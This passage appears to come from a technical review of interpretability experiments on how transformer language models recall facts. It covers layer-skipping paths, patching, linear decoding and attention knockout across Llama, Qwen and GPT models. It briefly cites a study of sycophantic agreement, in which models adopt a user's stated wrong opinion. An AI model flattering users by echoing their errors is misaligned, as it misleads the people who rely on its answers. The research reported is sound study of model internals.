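For three of the four columns, this arithmetic gives the same average number of skipped layers that Hochman and colleagues report, so counting from 0 is probably right. The exception is Qwen's alternative paths, where it gives 9.6 and they report 10.4. The Merkel illustration, which skips seven layers, is far from typical of Llama.

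An even build-up would produce a path that uses nearly every available layer. Suppose again that the margin between "German" and "English" starts at −4 and that each layer adds one unit. The name becomes sufficient after the fifth layer, when the margin reaches +1. Skipping any of the five would bring the margin back to zero, so the search would keep all of them. If a single layer made the whole change, the search would keep only that layer. Nearly all the paths in both models contained at least two layers, which counts against that version of the step account.

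It doesn't rule out a lookup that happens in one layer after some preparation. A five-layer path in Llama could consist of two layers that bring the parts of the name together, as in Pythia, one that retrieves the language, and two that put the result into a form that later heads can use. According to Hochman and colleagues, a layer on the path may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the state for the extraction, or convert what another layer has extracted. The search can't show which of these a layer does, and because it records only the top answer, it can't show how much each layer adds.

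Some relations seemed to need more layers than others. For example, questions about a continent sometimes had shorter paths than questions about a headquarters. But the ranking of relations differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths. Word order had no clear effect. Llama's paths ended later when the subject came before the relation, but Qwen's did not, and few prompts had that order.

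### Longer routes to the same answer

When the name no longer had to be ready by the original sufficiency layer, the search found an alternative path in 80.1 per cent of cases in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These paths ended much higher in the network and used more layers, so the upper layers can take over from the lower ones, but less efficiently. For about a third of the prompts (35.4 per cent in Llama and 32.8 per cent in Qwen), the beginning of the primary path also worked when combined with the end of the alternative one.

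This is more direct evidence of redundancy than self-repair after the removal of one layer, because it shows which other layers can compensate. It may also explain why edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a necessary processing stage, which need not be where the fact is stored.

The depth of the alternative paths depends on how the experimenter fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues froze Merkel's own state in those layers instead of inserting states about Gates, the average last layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. They guess that the Gates states force the model to build up the answer early enough to override them. The path lengths and the depth of the primary paths hardly changed, although the search limits the depth of the primary paths in advance. So the number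 of layers needed looks like a property of the model and the fact, but 13.93 can't be taken as the depth at which Llama stores a redundant copy.

Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses these deeper routes in an undisturbed run. The routes may be leftovers of training that only an intervention activates. But Hochman and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound on redundancy, because a greedy search with only two upper limits must miss many routes.

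### Moving the sufficient state on its own

If the state at the sufficiency layer contained the whole answer, it should work without the states that led up to it. Hochman and colleagues tested this with four interventions at the subject positions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model failed to produce the right answer:

| States at the subject positions | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
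|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal path up to the sufficiency layer, Gates above it | 99.50 | 94.95 | 99.40 | 94.35 |
| Gates below the sufficiency layer, sufficient state above it | 44.50 | 76.60 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Sufficient state in the path layers and above, Gates in the skipped layers | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.20 | 64.55 |
| Sufficient state in every layer | 37.00 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

The top row shows that the upper layers still need information from the subject's name. When the representation at the name becomes sufficient, the later positions don't yet hold enough information for the model to answer without it.

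The row below it matters most for the step account. When the sufficient state drove the upper layers without any earlier states about the same subject, it failed for 44.5 per cent of the facts in Llama and 56.05 per cent in Qwen. For many facts, then, the state that the lock picks out doesn't carry the answer by itself, and the model uses it together with what earlier layers passed on.

These failures may have another cause. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, point out that when an experimenter patches a subject at one layer, the layers below still hold the original subject, and attention can leak it to later positions. Suppose that what "is" reads from the layers up to 9 moves the margin two units towards the answer for the subject there, and that what it reads from the frozen state above always adds one unit for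 "German". With Merkel in the lower layers the margin is +3, but with Gates it is −1, because the two units against "German" outweigh the one for it.

The bottom row removes this leak, since no states about Gates remain, and the failure rates are still 37 and 62.65 per cent. But that intervention gives the lowest layers a state that several layers have already processed, which never happens in an ordinary run. In Qwen it fails even more often than the version that keeps the states about Gates in the lower layers, so this mismatch probably causes some of the failures.

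Ordinary patching suggests that the leak isn't the whole explanation. Agarwal patched the subject position in 83 cases, and in early and middle layers this worked 90 to 100 per cent of the time, even though the layers below the patch still held the other subject. Patching the final position in those layers worked only about 2.4 per cent of the time. The models and prompts differed between the studies, but the more important difference is that an ordinary patch lets the higher layers keep processing the name, whereas Hochman and colleagues freeze it. They also freeze it at the earliest layer that works, where the state may be barely sufficient. A state from a few layers higher might be enough to produce the answer on its own.

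### Layers that pass information on

A layer on the path can contribute in two ways. It can change the state at the name for the next layer on the path to use, or its attention heads can carry information from the name to later positions. To find out which layers have to carry information to later positions, Hochman and colleagues gave a layer the Gates input but restored its output at the name to what it would have been for Merkel. Later positions then receive information about Gates from that layer, while the next layer on the path still receives the Merkel state. If the answer stays the same, the layer only has to change the state at the name.

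In Llama, 50.1 per cent of the primary paths had at least one layer that also had to pass information on. Those paths had an average length of 7.4, against 4.4 for the rest. In Qwen the share was 63.8 per cent, and in the alternative paths it was above 80 per cent in both models. So in at least half of the cases, later positions need to read from the name before its representation is complete. This fits poorly with the idea that the model first completes the representation and then reads it once.

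About 15 per cent of all paths needed correct information from the name as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this because they assumed that the model would not have computed the answer by then. One possible explanation is that later positions receive the name itself, or part of it, from layer 0 and use it to find the answer.

### Knowing who she is and knowing what she speaks

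The same possibility affects every result in this section so far. Imagine two networks that both answer "German". In the first, the state at "Merkel" after layer 9 contains her language, and heads at "is" copy it. In the second, the state contains only a code that identifies her. Heads carry the code to "is", where an MLP combines it with the information that the question is about a mother tongue and looks up "German". Locking the name after layer 9 works in both networks, and so does moving the state into the Gates run. In the second network, however, layer 9 is where the model finishes identifying Merkel, and it recalls her language later, at "is".

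The low sufficiency layers make this a serious possibility, because models seem to work out names at about that depth. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) developed a method that moves a state into a different prompt designed to make the model describe the state's content. To find out whom a state represents, they used a prompt that lists a few names with descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With states from layers 1 and 2 of Vicuna 13B, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 produced a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 Diana herself. Across 400 subjects, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less so.

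*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives a more mechanical reason to expect the lowest layers to encode a subject's identity. It searched a 28-layer model for neurons that respond consistently to one entity and found them mainly in layers 0 to 5. Driving such a neuron in the opposite direction impaired recall about its entity in 131 of 200 cases and left recall about other entities nearly unaffected. In one example, the model lost facts about Obama but not about Trump. If one neuron gives access to many facts about a person, it probably represents the person rather than the facts. In the Michael Jordan test in Pythia, by contrast, the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly didn't matter for the others.

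One way to test what a subject's state contains is to take it from a prompt that asks a different question. If the state at "Merkel" in "The birthplace of Angela Merkel is" makes the model answer "German" when inserted into the Gates prompt, it can't contain only her birthplace. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and Xu found in 2025 that swapping subject states in this way has largely the same effect as changing the name in the text. This would happen whether the state were an identity code or a collection of facts about Merkel, including her language.

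Chen and colleagues measured how much of the effect carries over from one question to another. In one example, they replaced the software name SLIB with JDeveloper in questions about the programming language and recorded how the internal states halfway up the network changed. They then added that change to a question about the developer and checked how far the probabilities shifted between "Oracle Corporation", which developed JDeveloper, and "Java", its language. If the change worked as an identity code, the probabilities for each question should shift towards that question's own answer, just as they do when the name itself changes.

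When Chen and colleagues added the recorded change in Llama 3.2 1B, the error was 49 per cent lower than if they had predicted no shift. But most of this improvement came from a shift common to both questions, such as one towards "Oracle Corporation". For the part of the shift that should differ between the questions, the error was 11.4 per cent higher than if they had predicted nothing. The 7B and 8B versions of Qwen and Llama did better, and passed the planned tests for this part in one set of new subjects. A pure identity code therefore describes the small models poorly, but is more plausible for models of the size that Hochman and colleagues used. However, the recorded changes also covered the positions after the name, so they don't isolate the information in the subject's own state.

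### Reading the answer with a linear map

To find out whether "German" is already in the state at "Merkel", the experimenter has to read it without giving the network another chance to look it up. Hernandez and colleagues do this by replacing everything above the chosen layer with a single matrix and a fixed vector. Let $F(s)$ be the model's own computation, which turns the subject's state $s$ into the last state at the final position. For a given relation, they approximate it by

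$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\bigr)$$

$J_i$ is the Jacobian at the $i$-th example subject, a matrix that shows how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The average uses $n = 8$ examples. The factor $\beta$ corrects $W$, which underestimates how strongly the output responds. A value of 2.25 worked best for GPT-J.

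Since Merkel isn't among the eight examples, the map can't simply have memorised her language. If her state were an arbitrary code, a map fitted to eight other people should have no way of turning it into "German". If the map does produce "German", the state probably already contains something to do with that language. (The map comes from the model's own upper layers, so it could still include a lookup that those layers perform linearly.)

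Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations in GPT-J. For almost half of them, the map's top token matched the model's more than 60 per cent of the time. The same method worked much less well on the embeddings, so the layers in between must add something that makes the answer readable. They also ran the map backwards to find how to change a subject's state so that the model would give a different answer. These edits usually worked, and tended to work best for relations where the map matched the model most often, which suggests that the model uses the same information as the map.

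For company CEOs, however, the match never reached 6 per cent, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar range in OLMo 3 7B, from 87.5 per cent for capitals of countries to 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They could predict much of the variation without using the relation, by putting each subject's name into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and using the model's Jacobians to find which words the subject's state favoured. Linear maps tended to recover answers more accurately for relations whose answers ranked higher among these words. The rank correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and the correlation was positive in all seven models tested, including Qwen3 8B Base.

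Whether a subject's state contains an answer seems to depend on the fact. A linear map can extract a country's capital from the country's state, but not a father's name from a person's state. For facts like the father's name, the state may only identify the person, or it may encode the answer nonlinearly.

Scores for mother tongues need particular care. In one set of 100 subjects that Rohweder and colleagues drew from the standard data, 69 were French speakers, so a map that always produced "French" would be right 69% of the time. A fair test would compare the map's score with the score from always giving the most common answer, or use only subjects with a different mother tongue.

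Even a correct reading may come from something less specific than the answer. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps worked on the wrong relation more than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country something belongs to. A map for mother tongues might therefore extract "Germany" from the model's representation of Merkel and convert it to "German". By layer 9, the model would then have recalled a property that leads to the answer, but not yet singled out her language.

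How well a map can read an attribute also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a map could read an athlete's sport from layer 7 until layer 17, after which its success fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the upper layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on larger sets of facts and likewise found that answers were only weakly readable from the embeddings and much easier to read in middle and late layers. Both results hint that answers become readable somewhat later than Llama's average sufficiency layer of 4.61, which is what we would expect if the model identified the subject first. But these measurements come from different models, so they can't establish the order.

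### What Patchscopes can and can't show

Patchscopes can also extract a particular fact from a state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took a subject's state from an unrelated sentence, put it in place of "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x", and checked whether the right answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. In GPT-J, this worked for 47.8 per cent of the questions about company CEOs, averaged over source layers, compared with 5 per cent for a trained linear probe.

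On the same relation and model, linear readers recover almost nothing, while Patchscopes recovers the answer about half the time. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Patchscopes gets 20 tokens and can use whichever receiving layer works best. But we would also expect a gap if the state identified the company and later layers looked up its CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct output doesn't show that the state contained the answer. Success with Patchscopes is therefore weaker evidence than success with a linear map that the state contains the CEO and not just the company's identity.

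Hochman and colleagues tested the identity explanation on their own paths, using the version that asks for a description. They took the state at the last token of the name from each layer on a path and checked whether the model could write out the full name from that state. It could for 12.9 per cent of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen, out of nearly 2,000 names in each model. They conclude that a model can recall a fact about someone without first forming an explicit representation of who that person is.

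This result counts against the idea that sufficiency usually means a fully worked-out identity, but the test is demanding. The lock keeps the states at all the tokens of a name, while this test moves only the last one, so the moved state may lack "Angela". A representation can also be distinctive enough for a later lookup without containing the information needed to spell out the name. Judging how low 12.9 per cent is would require the success rate for the same names across all layers of an undisturbed run.

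The model also may not need to identify the subject exactly. Rohweder and colleagues found that the last few tokens of a name often dominate its representation. The state for the actor Barry Sobel, for example, favoured words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", which they trace to a rabbi named Henry Sobel. The surname "Merkel" might likewise be enough for "German" before the model has identified the former chancellor, in which case the state would pass the lock test but fail the identity test.

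A more direct test would make both measurements on the same prompts and model. The experimenter would find the sufficiency layer for each prompt by locking the name, then apply a linear map for that relation, fitted on other subjects, to the state at that layer. If the map produced "German" there, even for people whose surnames don't hint at their language, the answer would already be present at the name. If the map worked only on states from several layers higher, the early sufficient state would more likely encode the subject's identity, which later layers use to look up the answer. The result could well differ between mother tongues and CEOs, because linear maps vary so much between relations.

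## Finding when the answer takes control at the final position

Attention has to carry enough information from the state at "Merkel" to "is" before the state at "is" can determine the answer. To look for the depth at which this happens, an experimenter can block the connection between the two positions and see whether the answer gets worse, or move the state at "is" into a different prompt and see which answer the model gives.

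### Blocking attention between positions

Geva and colleagues used the first method, attention knockout, on GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2023. In every layer, each head scores the positions it can read, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. To stop "is" from reading "Merkel", the experimenter sets the score for that pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of the layer. This makes the weight zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. The experimenter then lets the run continue as usual and records how far the probability of the answer falls.

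The researchers did this with about 1,200 correctly completed facts for each model. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information can still pass through the layers next to a blocked one. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in lower layers. So information about the relation seemed to reach the final position before information about the subject. The subject's information arrived at the same depth whether the subject came first in the prompt or later.

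Some of the drop was unrelated to factual recall, because these models do badly whenever the final position can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20 per cent throughout layers 5 to 20 to less than 5 per cent. The two peaks remained, in the same order.

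Knockout reveals little about how suddenly the information arrives, since a window of nine layers blurs the curve, as it does in causal tracing. With single-layer windows, blocking the relation in GPT-2 had no significant effect, possibly because several layers carry the information or because other layers make up for the blocked one.

Geva and colleagues tested this more directly with a different measurement. They applied the model's output matrix to what each attention layer adds at the final position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention layer passed this test for 68.2 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 and 76.7 per cent in GPT-J. On average, 2.15 layers per fact passed in GPT-2 and 1.9 in GPT-J. These averages include facts for which no layer passed, so facts with at least one passing layer averaged about three in GPT-2 and two and a half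 in GPT-J. That is more than one layer, but a small fraction of GPT-2's 48. The true number may be higher, because the test misses layers that raise the answer's score without making it the top token.

### An exception in multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the knockout test on three multilingual models and found that information from the relation did not strictly arrive before information from the subject. Subject information still arrived late, but blocking the other tokens did damage at nearly every depth. In XGLM the damage was greatest in the early layers and continued to the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 it peaked once early and once late.

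The late peak may not come from the relation. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the positions of "mother tongue" can attend to her name, so blocking them also blocks any information about her that they carry. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone can't determine the path of the relation.

They then moved the state at the final position between prompts, and the order reappeared. For example, they moved the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". In middle layers, this tended to produce "Berlin", which combines the relation of the first prompt with the subject of the second. In higher layers, it produced "Paris". They also moved states between prompts in different languages and found an intermediate stage in XGLM and EuroLLM, where the final position held the relation and the output language but not yet the answer. In mT5, which reads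 the prompt with a separate encoder, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time.

The sublayers that supply the answer also varied. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs at the final position often made the answer the top prediction in languages other than English before any attention layer had done so. In such cases, the information passed from the subject to the final position may not yet be the finished answer.

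### Relation first, subject later

Agarwal used the same kind of transfer to find when both arrivals happen in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the eight prompt families ask for facts (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols), and the other five ask for words (past tenses, present participles, plurals, comparatives and opposites).

Subject transfer copies the final-position state from a prompt about Japan's capital into a prompt about France's capital, and succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Relation transfer takes the state from a prompt about France's language, and succeeds if the model answers "French". The table gives the onset layers, where the success rate reaches 40 per cent.

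| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Subject starts to beat relation | Switch between positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18–20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 24 | 24–26 |

The relation comes 10 to 16 layers before the subject, or 31 to 44 per cent of the network's depth.

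In the relation transfer test, "French" is also the answer to the prompt that the state came from, so the model could be copying a finished answer rather than applying a new relation to France. To rule this out, Agarwal took the state from a prompt about the language of Japan instead. The model should then output "French" if the state carries only the relation, or "Japanese" if it carries a finished answer. At the layers where the relation had the most influence, the model applied it to the original subject in 79 to 86 per cent of cases and copied the other prompt's answer in at most 11 per cent.

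The same pair of prompts also makes the two kinds of information compete. The model can give its original answer ("Paris"), an answer that reflects only the new relation ("French"), or the other prompt's answer ("Japanese"). "French"-type answers dominated in the middle layers and "Japanese"-type answers in the upper layers. The fifth column of the table gives the layer where "Japanese"-type answers overtook "French"-type ones, which was never more than two layers from the subject onset. Random vectors produced either type in less than 1 per cent of cases.

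Agarwal also added directions to the state instead of replacing it. These directions came from differences between prompts that vary only in the relation or only in the subject. In middle layers, relation directions changed the answer as intended in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 25 per cent for subject directions. In late layers, subject directions did so in 43 to 95 per cent.

The contrast seen in Llama 3 8B when the threshold changes holds in all four models. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the relation onset by 8 to 10 layers but the subject onset by at most two, so the relation seems to build up more slowly than the subject at the final position.

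### Why patching the name stops working

The last column of the table comes from the experiment in which Agarwal patched either the subject position or the final position. In early and middle layers, only patching the subject position worked reliably. In late layers, patching the final position worked in 88 to 97 per cent of cases, while patching the subject position worked in only 2 to 4 per cent.

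The reversal is to be expected, because a patch at the name comes too late once the heads at "is" have read what they need. This also means that the two curves are not independent evidence. Let $f(l)$ be the share of the relevant information that "is" has read from the name by layer $l$, and assume that the contributions simply add up. In the earlier example, the margin between "German" and "English" is +4 in the Merkel run and −4 in the Gates run. When the experimenter moves Merkel's states into the Gates run after layer $l$, the margins are

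$$m_{\text{final}}(l) = -4 + 8f(l), \qquad m_{\text{subject}}(l) = 4 - 8f(l)$$

Both are zero when $f(l)$ is one half. The patch at the final position should therefore start to work at about the layer where the patch at the name stops working, whether the information moves to "is" all in one layer or a little in each of ten. Agarwal presents the agreement between the experiments as evidence for the same transition from both. The agreement supports the location of the transition, but it would appear under either the gradual or the step account.

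The final state must start to control the answer at some layer, as with other onset layers, so only the depth and steepness of the transition are informative. In late layers, even states taken from unrelated prompts produced those prompts' answers in up to 92 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Agarwal tested every other layer and counted each transfer only as a success or a failure, so the data on steepness are too coarse to show whether any single prompt switches abruptly. The order doesn't depend on the 0.4 threshold, since the relation came first at all four thresholds tested.

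All eight templates also put the relation before the subject, as in "The capital of France is". The final position can then get information about the relation from tokens that had no access to the subject, which makes the two easy to separate. Geva and colleagues found the same sequence in prompts that put the subject first, but only with knockout and in older models.

Patching the subject position works from the earliest layers, when the state at "Japan" is little more than the token's embedding. As in the tests of sufficiency, the patch may only change which subject the prompt asks about. Its early success therefore doesn't establish Agarwal's claim that the late takeover is "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge", meaning that the information about the answer exists at the subject position all along. Knowledge of the answer could still emerge late, at any layer between the patch and the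 takeover.

### A jump within individual prompts

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the finer measurement that these experiments lack, though its subject is why models adopt a user's wrong opinion. To separate the effect of the opinion from ordinary answering, the researchers needed to know where an answer reaches the final position when the user expresses no opinion.

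They used four-option science questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and ended each prompt so that the next token would be an answer letter. For each question they wrote a second version that swaps the letters of the correct option and one wrong option but leaves their texts in place. If helium is option D in the first version, it is option B in the second. They kept only questions on which the model changed its answer to match such swaps, since a model that always says D may have memorised the letter.

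They then moved the final state from the first version into the second after each layer, and measured how far the answer went back from B to D. With $\Delta$ for the logit of D minus the logit of B, the recovery is

$$R(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

It starts at 0, because both prompts end in the same token, and must reach 1 at the last layer, because the last state determines the output.

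Chen and colleagues define the critical layer as the last one at which the median recovery across prompts is below 0.1. This was layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 17 in Mistral 7B Instruct and layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B. In all three models, the median then passed 0.66 within two layers.

This avoids most of the problems with the earlier curves. Recovery is a continuous measure, and the researchers tested every layer. At least 56 per cent of the rise fell within two layers, compared with about 15.5 per cent for a randomly cut curve. The critical layer was the same for any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131. The result doesn't depend on averaging either, because the last layer at which no prompt had recovered by half was also 16, 17 and 27, so individual prompts must have made most of the change soon afterwards.

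The logit lens results agreed with this. At the critical layer, the probability of the correct letter among the four was 0.23, 0.31 and 0.21 in the three models, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. In each model it first exceeded 0.4 one layer later. This is strong evidence that the answer takes control at the final position in a step.

### A letter or a fact

The event may not be factual recall, however. The two versions of each question contain the same facts, option texts and correct option. Everything the network does to work out that helium is right happens in both runs, so moving a state from one to the other can't reveal it. The patch detects only the difference between the runs, which is the letter attached to helium.

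Suppose that the Merkel question had "German" as its second option. By layer 12, the state at the final position might already encode "German" or "the second option", and either encoding would be the same whichever letter labeled that option. Recovery would stay at zero until the model converted this into a letter. The logit lens check would also miss the earlier encoding, because it compares only the scores of the four letters. The critical layer could therefore be where the model matches an answer it already has to a letter. Chen and colleagues call what happens at this layer "answer retrieval", which they define as writing an answer into the final state in a form ready for output. This definition doesn't require the model to recall the fact there.

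Another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supports this reading. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) removed the model's layers one by one, starting from the top. Its score declined steadily on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense that don't require it to answer with a letter. Its MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer, and then collapsed.

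They traced the collapse to two attention heads. One in layer 16 condenses each option into the state at the end of its line, and one in layer 17 lets the final position read the line of the correct option. A cut-down model that ended at layer 17 and kept only these two heads in its top two layers scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Without the layer 17 head, the score was about 26 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, while the average on the other six benchmarks stayed at 39 per cent.

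Layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues see recovery jump in the same model. If the jump marked the recall of facts, removing the head responsible should also have lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks. The cut-down model was already doing much worse on those benchmarks, so a small contribution from this head could have gone unnoticed. Still, the simplest explanation is that both studies found the layer where the model fetches an option from the prompt.

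Chen and colleagues also used TriviaQA, a set of questions with free-form answers, where they could have looked for the same step without answer letters. Instead, they used it to check that the same heads carried the user's opinion in both formats. They also moved the outputs of heads between unrelated TriviaQA questions, and found that moving the late heads' outputs transferred an answer, while moving the opinion heads' outputs mostly did not. But the answer was the wrong one that the user had stated, so the late heads could have copied it from the prompt.

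When they moved the final state from a prompt without a user's opinion into one with a wrong opinion, the correct answer began to recover at around layer 12 in Llama. The opinion was therefore already influencing the outcome about five layers before the lens showed any preference among the letters. A recalled fact could likewise influence the answer before the lens shows it.

### Recall from the weights and lookup in the prompt

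Fetching an option by its letter is a form of lookup in the prompt, and there are signs that such lookup happens more suddenly than recall from the weights. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the most direct comparison, using models that mix two kinds of attention. Softmax attention, the ordinary kind, can read any earlier position directly. Linear attention condenses the text so far into a memory of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for long texts but makes exact lookups harder. Qwen3.5 9B has 32 layers, and every fourth one uses softmax attention.

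To test lookup in the prompt, they gave the model a dictionary of eight arbitrary pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They cut the network off after a given layer and fed the state directly into the output step, as a logit lens does. The answer was whichever of the eight values had the highest score. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and the full model as 1:

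$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{full accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On the dictionary task, the model did no better than guessing when it kept only the layers up to 18. Adding layer 19, a softmax layer, raised normalised accuracy from 0 to 0.67. By comparison, the average score on the six benchmarks used by Bick and colleagues improved steadily with depth. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model retained 0.94 of its accuracy on the dictionary task but only 0.47 on the benchmarks.

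The two curves differ in several ways besides the source of the information, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that a model looks things up in its prompt at one layer and recalls facts gradually.

The dictionary questions all have the same form, so the model is likely to start answering them correctly at the same layer. The benchmarks contain thousands of different questions, and even if the model became able to answer each one suddenly, at a different layer, average accuracy would still rise gradually. The benchmarks also test more than recall. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene, and PIQA whether it knows how to achieve everyday physical goals. A model answers these questions by assigning a probability to a whole phrase, so a truncated network can fail because it models language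 poorly, even if it has the fact. In the dictionary task, the correct token only has to outscore seven others.

The hybrid design also makes a jump more likely. If only softmax layers can perform the lookup, it could happen in just eight layers. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has softmax attention, so the lookup could spread over neighbouring layers.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of answer whether the model recalls it or reads it from the prompt. In one set of prompts, the model would complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" from memory. In the other, it would complete the same sentence about one of eight invented people, after a list that gives a language for each. The experimenter would use the same eight languages as candidates in both sets and record the margin for each prompt after each layer. If the margin still rose in one layer for the invented people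 and over many for the real ones, the difference would come from recall.

### Sharp arrival after slow preparation

Even a perfect step at the final position would not show whether the network recalled the fact gradually or in a single step. Suppose the first 16 layers each add a sixteenth of the support for "German" to the state at "Merkel", and one head in layer 17 then copies all of it to "is". This network recalls the fact gradually, but patching the final position would show no effect up to layer 16 and the full effect from layer 17 onwards. A gradual rise at the final position could mislead too. If layer 5 retrieves "German" in a single step and heads in layers 12 to 21 each copy a tenth of the support to "is", patching would show an even rise over those ten layers.

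Zeng and colleagues found a case like the first one, except that the model looks up the answer in the prompt and the preparation happens at the final position itself. Layer 19, a softmax layer, can find "mango" in the dictionary only if the final state contains information about what to look for. Three linear attention layers, 16 to 18, prepare this information. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with those from a prompt about another key, the model gave that key's value in 99 per cent of cases. Replacing the output of any one of the three alone never had this effect, so the lookup that appears at layer 19 depends on work shared by several layers.

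After those three layers of attention were removed, the model still answered every question correctly, because softmax layers 23 and 27 made up for the loss. The damage showed only in the continuous measures. The margin over an alternative value fell from 23.8 to 11.6, and layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. In the larger Qwen3.5 27B, no single group of linear layers could redirect the lookup. Five groups, which guide different softmax layers, had to be changed together, and this changed the answer in 98 per cent of cases. The answer may therefore arrive sharply in the 9B model partly because that model is smaller.

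To test how processing at the subject position affects fact recall, Geva and colleagues took the subject's states after layers 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 of GPT-2 and fed them to the attention layers above in place of the current states. With early states, the share of facts for which attention brought the answer to the final position fell by up to half. Whether attention retrieves the answer therefore depends on how far the network has processed the subject, although the first layer alone accounted for a large part of the improvement from using later states.

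Attention heads may do some of the recall. When an attention layer made the answer the top prediction at the final position, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, as read through the output matrix. Part of this gap may arise because the subject's state holds the answer in a form the matrix can't decode. But in 30.2 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject directly to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". For facts like these, the model retrieves part of the answer from its weights in the same layer where the answer reaches the final position.

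A more detailed version of the out-of-date test could separate the gradual or sudden preparation of the state at the name from the answer's arrival at the final position. The experimenter would choose the layer where the answer arrives, give its heads the state at "Merkel" from each lower layer in turn, and record the margin for "German" each time. Because the reading layer stays fixed, the curve would show only how the state at the name develops. A steady climb would mean that the state is prepared gradually even though the answer arrives abruptly, and a jump would mean that one layer at the name makes most of the change. Some early states would fail only because their format differs from the one the heads normally read. To estimate how much this matters, the experimenter could first translate each state into the arrival layer's format, using a map trained on other names and ordinary text,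 and see whether the curve changes shape.

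## Testing whether the state moves smoothly or switches

A recalled answer can appear suddenly because the state changes a lot in one layer, or because the rest of the network responds abruptly to a small change in the state. Rana's experiments measure how much the state changes from layer to layer on ordinary factual questions. Experimenters measure the network's response by mixing two states and observing how the output changes, but they have mostly used prompts that don't ask for facts.

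### Grouping questions by their answer

Rana built 2,256 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose facts that share 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. "Argentina", for example, can answer a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Each fact has a plain question and up to two rewordings. The subjects range from famous to obscure, so the four models got many questions wrong.

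After every layer, Rana recorded the state at the final position. The centroid of an answer $a$ is the average state of the training questions that the model answered with $a$:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

Here $Q_a$ is the set of those questions and $h_q$ is the state for question $q$. The centroids are based on the model's answers, whether or not they are correct, so a question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid of Chile.

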